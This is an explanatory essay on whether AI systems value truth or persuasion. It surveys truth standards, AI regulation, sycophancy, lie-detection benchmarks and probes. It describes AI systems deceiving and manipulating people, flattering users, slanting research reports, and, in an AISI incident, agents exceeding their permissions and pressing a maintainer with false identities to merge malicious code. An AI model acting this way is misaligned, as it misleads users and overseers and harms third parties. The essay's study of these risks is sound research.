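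Much non-fiction also describes people finding out that they were wrong, as in reports of failed experiments, bridge collapses and lost elections. A model could learn one picture of the world and record how each speaker's beliefs differ from it, which would be far more efficient than learning a separate set of facts for every speaker and every story. Even fantasy novels keep most of ordinary reality, such as water being wet and fire burning.

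This argument is a strong reason to doubt that a language model can only average opinions. It is weaker on subjects where the text rarely records claims being tested against the facts. If every surviving document from a country praises its harvests, the model has less to learn from than it does in the story about the phone. The argument also doesn't show which concepts a model will use to answer a question. A model might store the facts of physics, the teachings of a church and the rules of vampire stories in similar ways, and use each in the right context. Later training could then teach it to answer questions according to an official doctrine.

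Logical consistency would not be enough to identify the concept of reality either. Munn and colleagues describe one method that searches inside a model for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Truth has that property, but so does agreement with a consistent doctrine. A loyal Lysenkoist, for example, would also have rejected the negation of everything he accepted.

Munn and colleagues argue that language models can't check claims against the world, so one trained only on European texts from before 1500 would never move beyond an Earth-centred view of the universe. This describes the models they studied better than it describes systems that can run code, search for new evidence and train on problems with checkable answers. Such systems sometimes get results that human opinion doesn't affect, though much more often in programming than in history or politics.

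### Sincere deference and indifference

Suppose an agriculture ministry has announced that chilled wheat seed passes its frost resistance on to the next generation. A farmer who trusts the ministry asks two AI advisers whether this is true, and both answer "yes". The first adviser sincerely equates truth with the ministry's approval. The second is indifferent to truth and wants only to please the farmer. Their answers differ when the circumstances change.

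| Situation | Equates truth with the ministry's approval | Indifferent to truth and wants to please |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer trusts the ministry | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The farmer thinks the claim is nonsense | "Yes" | "No" |
| The ministry withdraws the claim | "No", to every farmer | Whatever each farmer hopes to hear |
| The farmer asks whether the ministry could be wrong about wheat | "No" | Whatever the farmer hopes to hear |

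The first adviser cares about being right by its own standard, so it would study the ministry's announcements closely and correct itself if it misread one. Like the deferential LatGPT, it could do well on the Bullshit Index, while the second adviser would do badly unless farmers' hopes happened to match its beliefs.

The damage the first adviser could do depends on whether its standard shapes its beliefs or only its use of the word "true". The farmer could test this by asking how many plants from the new seed would survive a hard frost. If the adviser predicts that most will die, its beliefs about the world are intact and it merely uses "true" to mean "approved", so the farmer could get useful advice by avoiding the word. If it predicts that most will live, and would order the seed for its own fields, the doctrine has replaced its knowledge of wheat.

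A system that equated truth with general acceptance would also have an unusual reason to persuade people. Someone who cares about saying only true things has to give up a claim they find to be false. This system could instead make the claim true, by its own standard, by converting the people who reject it. Its concern for truth would then encourage persuasion, which such a concern normally restrains. The adviser that defers to the ministry could do the same if it can influence the ministry. Peirce's standard encourages this far less, because converting the doubters wouldn't change what further inquiry would find.

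### Who sets the standard for AI

Governments and companies have begun to write down what they mean by a truthful model. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", a model should not favour ideological dogmas, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

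The first principle is close to the correspondence theory, and supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and other historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. Critics reply that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma but names no opposing dogma, so a government with its own political interests helps decide which beliefs count as bias. The order's description of truth can be sound even if the government is a poor judge of what is true, and a company that wants the government's contract has an incentive to satisfy it.

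China openly writes doctrine into its AI rules. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also forbid discrimination and require providers to take steps to make their output more accurate. An earlier draft had required the content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. A technical document from February 2024 called for testing models on two sets of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history.

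Chinese officials defend such rules as protection for users and for social stability, and some of the provisions would be unremarkable in other countries. But when an accurate answer conflicts with the political requirements, the rules leave little doubt that the requirements come first. A model that refuses to answer isn't making a false statement, and it may keep an accurate belief that it has learned not to express. This makes censored models useful test cases. The second set of questions could affect beliefs more, because the model has to answer them and the authorities have views about what it should say.

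Elon Musk has said that his company xAI aims to build an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible, even when the truth is politically incorrect. Its chatbot, Grok, has a mixed record. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July it praised Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised and said a faulty update had made Grok too ready to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Shortly afterwards, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects, and xAI changed the model's instructions again.

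The July failures resemble this section's two conceptions quite closely, since Grok followed first a crowd and then its owner. But Grok has also contradicted Musk in public. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and Musk accused it of repeating what the media said. His supporters can fairly argue that established sources share errors and that a model should be able to question them, but replacing those sources with the owner's opinion wouldn't make the model better at finding the truth.

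OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, tells them not to lie, flatter or pursue an agenda of their own. It describes the aim as seeking the truth together with the user. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to assert only what it believes to be true and to avoid even white lies. It also explicitly rejects the method of authority by asking Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

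Both documents are statements of intent, and critics can reasonably object that each company writes its own standard and largely judges its own compliance. If raters or grading models mark departures from the official position as errors, thousands of those scores may influence a model more than a sentence in its constitution does. Rewarding well-supported disagreement instead requires raters or grading models to recognise it, which is difficult because a crank's arguments can also look well supported.

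### Truthfulness standards and "Ministries of Truth"

Evans and colleagues, who warned in 2021 about "optimised falsehoods", proposed that outside institutions should help set the standard. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. Industry could run these bodies, or governments could create them by law. The standard doesn't require anyone to prove what a machine believed or intended, and it could become stricter as the technology improved.

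They also had to decide how severely to judge different falsehoods. A draft scoring rule that they left out of the paper raised a statement's degree of falsehood to the fourth power. One completely false statement would count as 1, while four statements that were each 25% false would count as only about 0.016 in total (4 × 0.25⁴). Without the fourth power, those four would together count as much as the completely false one. The exponent was a guess, and such choices give an adjudicator a lot of discretion.

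A reader who commented on the paper online feared that the proposal could do more harm than good. If developers trained AI systems to attract clicks, the systems would talk a lot of nonsense and people would learn to distrust them. But if politicians and company heads adopted the proposal, they might create "Ministries of Truth" that trained systems to follow the party line and called this truthfulness. Where the party line was false, the systems would learn either to deceive people or to believe the falsehoods themselves. People would also trust them more because these prestigious institutions had certified them. The reader still considered the paper important and wanted such research to continue.

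Evans and colleagues had themselves warned that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. In reply, they argued that some regulation was likely anyway once AI systems had repeatedly deceived people, so the realistic choice was between better and worse rules. They also doubted that people would learn to distrust AI systems if nobody intervened. Companies have little use for a system that talks obvious nonsense, so most systems would be fairly accurate on uncontroversial subjects, which would make their errors elsewhere more believable. Human charlatans keep devoted followers for years, and an AI system could imitate their methods. The critic accepted that regulation was likely but thought the rules the paper inspired might not be much better than those that would have come anyway.

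They disagreed more about why having several evaluators would help than about whether to have them. Evans and colleagues noted that more bodies would give an interest group more chances to capture one. The critic thought that most influential evaluators were already captured to some degree, so more bodies would improve the chance that at least one avoided capture. Suppose there are five bodies, and the chance of each being captured is independent of what happens to the others. If that chance is 10%, the chance that at least one is captured is about 41%. If it is 80%, the chance that at least one avoids capture is about 67%. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because one government could pressure all five at once.

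Capture also matters more when a ruling is hard to check. Any customer could disprove a certifier's false ruling that a phone had 5G, but a false ruling on whether a minimum wage reduces employment would be much harder to correct. For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggested penalising only overconfidence, so that a system could take either side if it acknowledged the disagreement. Another reader replied that partisans may treat even a cautious statement of the opposing view as bad faith, and that people also disagree about which questions are controversial. Soviet officials in 1948, for example, would have said that the inheritance of acquired characteristics was no longer in dispute.

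## How a system that valued persuasion would behave

How a persuader treats people depends mostly on what it wants from them, and less on whether it holds accurate beliefs, believes its own arguments or defers to a doctrine. At least three goals could pass for "valuing persuasion", and an assistant in a phone shop could have any of them. The *seller* wants sales, and changes people's minds only because this helps it sell. The *advocate* wants people to hold a particular belief, such as that Norda, an invented maker, builds the most reliable phones, even when this brings in no money. The *influence-seeker* wants to affect what people believe, but doesn't care which beliefs they end up with.

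| | Seller | Advocate | Influence-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it tells the truth | When the truth sells at least as well | When the truth favours Norda, or when honesty on other subjects earns trust | When the truth would change beliefs more than a falsehood |
| When it stops | Once the sale is final | Once the customer is convinced, though it returns if doubts do | When it can't change anyone's beliefs any further |
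| Whom it prefers to talk to | People who are nearly ready to buy | People who doubt Norda, and people whom others listen to | People who are easily moved in any direction |
| What it does with evidence against Norda | Mentions it if returned phones would cost more than a lost sale | Hides or disputes it, even if this loses a sale | Shows it to people who like Norda |

The three assistants would treat customers who already like Norda differently. Suppose any assistant can move a customer halfway towards certainty or halfway towards disbelief. A fan who is 90% confident in Norda could go up 5 points or down 45, and a doubter at 30% could go up 35 or down 15. The advocate would spend its time on the doubter. The influence-seeker would praise Norda to the doubter and criticize it to the fan. The seller would make the sale to the fan without trying to persuade them further.

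A system that valued only influence would have little reason to flatter people, because agreeing with them mostly leaves their beliefs unchanged. It might flatter someone to win their trust before changing their mind, but a system that always agrees probably has a different goal.

A system that values persuasion is easy to mistake for a sincere enthusiast. Suppose both recommend Norda phones, and a test report shows that the phones break more often than others. An enthusiast who accepts the report will stop recommending them. The system may accept the report too, since it has reason to study evidence against its position closely, but it will keep recommending the phones because its goal is to persuade people that they are good, whether or not that is true.

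A system might also value the power to change beliefs more than actually changing them. Such a system would try to make people depend on it and could then go years without trying to change their opinions, which would make its goal much harder to recognise.

### Agents rewarded for influence

Researchers have built something close to an influence-seeker, though only in simple computer games. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect apples in two games where a group does best if its members cooperate. In one experiment the agents could send each other messages, and each earned a reward for how much its message changed what another agent did next:

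$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a \mid m)\,\|\,p(a)\big)$$

Here p(a | m) gives the probabilities of the listener's possible actions after message m, p(a) gives their average over all the messages the speaker could send, and D_KL measures how far apart these two distributions are. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to send either of two messages, and the listener goes north 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. The average is 50%, so the reward for each message is about 0.37. The reward for a message that the listener ignores is zero. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) puts it, the reward counts an agent's effect on others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

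The agents were nevertheless helpful. Groups trained with the influence reward collected more apples, and in one game the best results came when the part of the agent that chose messages got no reward for apples. The agents most influenced by others also tended to collect the most, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

Jaques and colleagues argue that this happened because listeners were rewarded only for collecting apples, so they had no reason to act on a message that didn't help them find any. The agents also met repeatedly, so listeners would have learned to ignore a liar. Jaques and colleagues warn that this may not hold for one-off encounters. The experiment also rewarded agents for influencing actions, and the agents had nothing like the beliefs that a person could be argued into.

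### Advice to one person

The seller is the most familiar danger for someone asking an assistant for advice. Williams and colleagues found two other examples in assistants they trained on simulated ratings. In one scenario, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the short term and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the harms, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic. In the other scenario, the assistant inferred users' political opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

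The political result, in which the system agreed with users' views, is what we would expect from a system that seeks high ratings. A system promoting its own politics would have pushed everyone towards the same views, and one seeking influence would have gained little by agreeing with users.

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed similar behaviour with real users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

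OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Before release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

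Of the three goals, only the seller's fits this episode, and the model may not have had even that one. If raters favour agreeable replies, training will make such replies more common, whether or not the model has a goal about ratings. OpenAI's account is also an early assessment of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are another case. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports on a working paper co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, which found that many of these apps answered a user's goodbye with emotionally manipulative messages. Users then stayed longer, and their activity after saying goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. A system that valued keeping people's time might behave this way, but so could one that was imitating what it had read.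 *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model is by imitation of manipulative text on the internet. Characters in fiction often plead with departing lovers, and a chatbot playing a lover might do the same. The companies may also have designed the apps to behave this way.

### Research that readers can't check

The reader of a research report often has to trust whoever wrote it. Suppose a company asks an AI system to test a training method meant to make models more honest, and the method does nothing. If the method has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. A report that described only the tests the method passed could mislead the company without containing a false sentence.

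A seller that wanted managers to approve its reports would write this report if the managers liked good news. An advocate that wanted them to believe the next model was safe would write it even if they rewarded bad news, and would report everything else honestly to protect its reputation. An influence-seeker would report whatever contradicted the managers' expectations, so it would err in both directions. The company could prevent this trick by keeping a record of all 20 tests, but a system that also chose which tests to run could still slant the results. That would be especially harmful in safety research, because the company might use the findings to decide how far to trust its later systems.

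#### A well-meaning system with the wrong philosophy

A system could also mislead people while sincerely trying to help them. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes suggests that the bigger danger may come after developers have solved alignment in some narrow sense, if people still aren't "philosophically competent" enough to cope with powerful persuasion. A commenter on the essay considered philosophy the hardest case. We can ask people whether an argument persuaded them as easily in philosophy as in any other subject, but we have little idea what makes a philosophical argument correct.

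Some writers developed this worry further in 2026. Suppose developers want a system that is good at ethics, so they ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments. This trains the system to convince philosophers. It might then sincerely adopt a mistaken theory of what present people owe to future ones and defend it better than anyone has ever defended a theory. If governments acted on that theory, they might do something irreversible.

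Unlike a seller, an advocate or an influence-seeker, this system wants people to know the truth and would withdraw its theory if it found the mistake, so checking its motives would reveal nothing wrong. One idea is to train the system on questions with provable answers and penalise it whenever it convinces a judge of something false. This might teach it to avoid persuasive errors in mathematics without improving its ethics, and the system would need a supply of persuasive errors to learn from. It is more reassuring that philosophers seldom agree for long, because a theory that had to survive decades of criticism would be less dangerous than one that a government adopted within a year.

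### Making the audience easier to persuade

A system that valued persuasion could also change who is in its audience or how they think. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the simplest version of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, developers might score a news recommender on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by understanding its users better, or by making them more predictable, either by narrowing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

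Such shifts can be good. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, as its designers intended. Krueger and colleagues were concerned about shifts that designers didn't intend, and they distinguished between an incentive that exists and one that a system learns to act on. A recommender that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded for changing tomorrow's users, so it doesn't learn to act on the incentive to change them.

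A small experiment tested whether a program would learn to make worse guesses now so that later ones would be easier. The program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round and is easier to guess. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to the program's average squared error in the current round. Programs that learned in the ordinary way almost never did this.

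Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer of selection by training many copies in parallel and regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the sacrifice, although the scoring had not changed.

The same thing happened on a simulated news site. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who saw what they liked came back more often. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed more, and both those interests and the makeup of the audience changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. The simulation shows that a developer could uncover the incentive by accident,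 but not how easily real readers change, because Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into it.

They also tried to fix this by repeatedly moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

Nothing in these experiments had the goal of changing anyone. But a company that releases successive models and keeps whichever version users rate highest selects in a somewhat similar way. Users who dislike flattery may leave, and the next ratings would then come from those who stayed.

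A system with a goal of its own could deliberately reshape its audience, and each of the three goals would favor a different audience. The seller would want customers who don't return phones. The advocate would want people who distrust Norda's critics and teach their children to do the same. The influence-seeker would want people to remain changeable, so it would work against the fixed convictions the advocate was trying to create.

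### Institutions

Barnes describes how a whole society could change if people's convictions became fixed. Ideologies compete, and those that spread aggressively and keep their followers tend to grow. At present, ideologies lose a lot when they are passed on, because children disagree with their parents, and true ideas have some advantage. Highly persuasive AI could weaken both checks. Parents who feared that someone else's AI might manipulate their children would then have a reason to let the children hear only approved views. In the extreme case, society would split into groups that could no longer cooperate, or an authoritarian government would become permanent.

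Barnes sketched three scenarios in 2021, each at five and ten years, or roughly 2026 and 2031.

| Scenario | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 30% of young single people regularly use an AI companion, and marketers pay for it to promote products | Companies use companions to turn the public against regulation, and authoritarian states use AI tutors to instil ideology |
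| Central | Assistants learn to argue well for the user's position and badly for others | About 1% of people give money to small AI-driven cults or regularly chat with an AI that promotes one |
| Optimistic | Assistants are useful but obviously not very trustworthy | Most people prefer assistants that independent bodies have certified as truthful |

In the first stage of her central scenario, Barnes expected companies to improve assistants using feedback that only loosely tracked the truth, which is close to what happened with the GPT-4o update. She was much less sure about stronger forms of persuasion, and called her estimates "very made-up numbers". She gave a 15% chance that, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, developers could build a system that half of people would trust above other sources after talking to it, even if warned that it might lie. She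 gave 30% to a companion with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant that people relied on for whatever they couldn't check.

Trusted AI assistants were central to arguments about highly persuasive AI in 2026. Suppose a transport minister's assistant has been right about budgets, bridge repairs and parliamentary votes for two years. It then tells her, falsely, that the office which audits AI systems is wasting public money. Her staff's briefing makes the same claim, but they wrote it with the same assistant, which also selected the objections she reads. She has good reason to believe the assistant and few independent ways to check what it says, so it doesn't need to be extraordinarily eloquent to persuade her.

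Critics reply that human experts also exaggerate the importance of their own fields, and democracies have survived their advice. This objection is fair as long as ministers can follow the subject and consult rival experts. It is weaker if events move so fast that ministers can only accept the advice they are given, although the problem would then be dependence on a competent adviser more than persuasion.

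Institutions also depend on individuals who can say no, and an AI system may try to persuade those people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported such a case in August 2026. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

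This behavior fits a system that uses persuasion as a means to an end. The agent pressed the person whose approval it needed, and nothing in the report suggests that it cared what he or anyone else believed beyond that. AISI similarly explains that nobody told the agent to deceive, and that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". In some runs, faulty instructions had also led agents to think that no permitted solution existed, though other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, the case is weaker evidence of how it would treat real people.

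### Why the influence might stay small

An advocate might want to change a country's beliefs and have little success, because most voters will never agree to a conversation with it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 462* that the experimental evidence that AI can out-persuade expert humans is "definitive", but the people in such studies have agreed to have the conversation.

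Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, examined the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They conclude that other factors, including politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more than generative AI, which many commentators had predicted would have a large influence. They also conclude that mass persuasion is hard whatever tools people use. Barnes makes a similar point with figures from before chatbots were common. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017, and the propaganda effects she found in a review were mostly small, such as one or two percentage points of the vote.

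This is good evidence about campaigns, where opponents answer back and many people have made up their minds, but weaker evidence about an assistant that someone consults every day. Barnes compares such an assistant to an opinionated spouse, who probably has much more influence than an advertisement. A reader of her essay also argued that ideologies with access to AI could gain a great deal of ground without any dramatic new ability, if AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of ordinary propaganda.

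People also discount what they hear from sources with a stake in persuading them. Barnes argues that our ancestors probably faced strong pressure to avoid being manipulated, so a stranger is unlikely to find an easy way to change what we do. She mentions MKUltra, a Cold War CIA programme that sought extreme methods of manipulation without much success, though she doubts that it was well run. Such discounting works best against a seller, whose interest is obvious, and less well against an advocate whose goal is unknown, particularly one that has earned trust by giving accurate advice on everything else.

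Competing systems could expose deceptions that people miss, as opponents do in a debate. Influence-seekers would be eager to correct one another because each wants to overturn settled beliefs, though they would attack true beliefs as readily as false ones. But two assistants that learned from the same kind of ratings might flatter a customer in the same way, and neither would gain by objecting. Systems with different goals could also cooperate if they would both lose their audience by exposing each other.

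Competition also does little to help someone whose assistant summarises all their news, because the assistant can leave out whatever a rival system has found. Barnes therefore thinks it matters whether truthful assistants or powerful persuaders come first. People who already rely on a truthful assistant when the persuaders arrive could use it to filter out manipulation. If the persuaders come first, whoever controls them could take over the efforts to certify which systems are truthful.

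## How to test for a preference for persuasion

An honest AI assistant and one that says whatever people will accept would usually give the same answers, but a body that certified assistants as truthful would have to tell them apart. Evidence that a model prefers persuasion to truth comes in four levels, each harder to establish than the last.

| What a tester must show | Example from the phone shop | What else could explain it |
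|---|---|---|
| The model's claims depart from its elicited belief | Asked neutrally, it answers that a phone lacks 5G, then it tells a shopper the phone has 5G | Carelessness, or an instruction to make the claim |
| They depart towards what the audience will accept | It says "yes" to shoppers who hope for 5G and "no" to shoppers who distrust 5G | A habit of flattery that is limited to shops |
| The pattern holds across settings and at a cost | It does the same with loans and medicines, even when it loses marks for accuracy | A general interest in approval or sales |
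| It remains when persuasion serves no further end | It keeps making the case for the phone after a final sale | A habit with no goal behind it |

A system that uses persuasion only to sell things could produce all of this evidence except the last kind. Most existing tests check only whether a system's claims differ from its beliefs.

### Claims against beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, introduced a large test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and each concerns a fact with a known answer. The test has three steps:

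1. The model receives a "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to say something false. For example, private instructions may state a fact and encourage the model to tell the user a different story.
2. In separate conversations, the tester asks neutral questions about the same fact. The main question comes up three times, and yes-or-no facts also get two related questions. If the answers conflict, the tester records that the model has no belief. (When the instructions supply the fact, the tester skips this step.)
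3. Another language model reads the answers and notes which version of the fact each one asserts. A program then compares the claim with the belief.

A model that sincerely believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure counts as honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). In early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied, its reply matched the test's result in 83.6% of the clear cases.

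More recent models vary widely. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on the 500 private examples, scores models by the share of examples in which they don't lie, and the scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with reasoning on, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 45%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's published summary of results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for the other models it compares.

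Newer models also don't always lie less than their predecessors. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained the model to be honest and that this reduces deception. But The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that Grok 4.1 lied in 49% of MASK examples with reasoning and 46% without, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

The ranking counts a response as honest if the model evades the question or has no stable belief, and Scale Labs reports that these cases make up about 25 to 35% of the total. A model can therefore score 95% while stating its belief in only 60 to 70% of examples. The automatic verdicts also agreed with human ones in only 86.4% of 150 checked examples. This matters most for models that seldom lie, because a few wrong verdicts could outnumber the real lies.

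Some verdicts are debatable even for people. In one example, a user's draft states that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continues the draft. MASK labels this as taking no position. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic lie detector, reports that the detector classified such continuations as assertions, and that they made up 11 of its 13 false alarms in that category.

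The more basic limitation of MASK is that the pressure to lie often comes from instructions. In most categories, 15 to 25% of the prompts explicitly ask the model to contradict its belief, and about half of the disinformation prompts do. A model that lies in those cases may only be following instructions. MASK also doesn't vary what the listener hopes to hear, so it can't show whether a model changes its claims to suit its audience.

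Ren and colleagues looked for a link between lying and preferences. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, then calculated how strongly each model favoured the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less, with a correlation of −0.52 in the version that included every example. This is suggestive, but a model that has learned to give respectable answers might do well on both measures without caring about honesty.

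MASK measures a model's willingness to lie, not its skill at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the secret impostor. It found no significant relationship, but with only 12 models it could have missed a real one.

### Attempts to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presents the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, developed with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI to measure whether a model tries to change someone's mind, regardless of whether it succeeds. The researchers instruct one model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts with at most 20% confidence in the statement. The two talk for three rounds. A third model labels each of the persuader's messages as a persuasion attempt or not, and a fourth identifies refusals. The 600 statements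 range from harmless opinions and facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence.

Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user of the most harmful statements in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every request to help carry out the acts involved. Its developers had evidently trained it more thoroughly to refuse direct help than to refuse to persuade.

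*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions of several models made far fewer attempts to persuade after FAR.AI shared its findings with the developers. The improvement did not last at every company. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of the most harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, compared with 35% of cases for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90% when set to use little reasoning to about 25% when set to use more. Begmuratov's *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* recorded persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories in 85 to 100% of cases for four open models.

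Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures compliance with an explicit instruction. A refusal therefore doesn't show that a model has no wish to change beliefs. A system that wanted lasting influence would have good reason to refuse to recruit for terrorists, because complying would ruin its reputation.

The test could come closer to measuring preference if users asked for information and the model had no instruction to persuade. But explaining is hard to distinguish from persuading. The test counts a message as persuasion if its apparent goal is "shaping, reinforcing, or changing" what someone believes, which could include a chemistry lesson. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.76 on the most harmful topics but only 0.15 on harmless facts. A tester would do better to send the same question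 from users with different opinions and check whether the model selects different facts for each.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's answers to neutral questions may not show what it believes, so researchers also look inside it. The usual tool is a probe, which reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The researcher collects statements whose truth is known, runs the model on each, and records its activations as a list of numbers *h*. The researcher then finds the weights *w* and constant *b* for which this formula best predicts which statements are true:

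$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If the probe later gives "this phone has 5G" a probability of 5% while the model tells a shopper that the phone has 5G, the tester has evidence of a lie.

The main objection is that the probe may have found something other than truth. "Paris is in France" is true, most writers believe it, and so would almost any character in a novel. A probe fitted to statements like this could be tracking any of these properties. Training could lead a language model to track all of them, since each helps it predict text.

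Researchers can narrow down which property a probe detects by testing it on statements where these properties differ. In the story about the phone stolen from a shop's storeroom, a probe for truth should reject "the phone is in the storeroom", while a probe for what the manager believes should accept it. Popular misconceptions can separate truth from common opinion in the same way. But someone has to label these statements, so the method is least reassuring on questions where the model knows more than the people testing it.

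Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that pushing Llama-3.3-70B's activations in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The direction therefore affects what the model says, but it could represent something like reluctance to play an assigned role, which would also reduce lying on MASK.

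#### Models that hide known answers

To test whether any of these tools work, researchers need models that hide something the researchers already know. They often train a model to keep a secret, but such a secret may be unusually easy to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead uses open Chinese models that their developers trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models usually refuse to answer, evade the question or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the censored knowledge.

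Casademunt and colleagues chose 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B answered especially inaccurately. For the answers, they gathered more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini and had another model check them. They then compared ways to get the truth out of two Qwen3 models. Three worked best:

- They removed the usual chat format and let the model continue a document as if it were predicting ordinary text.
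- They showed it 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions first.
- They trained it further on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China.

The best techniques also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference.

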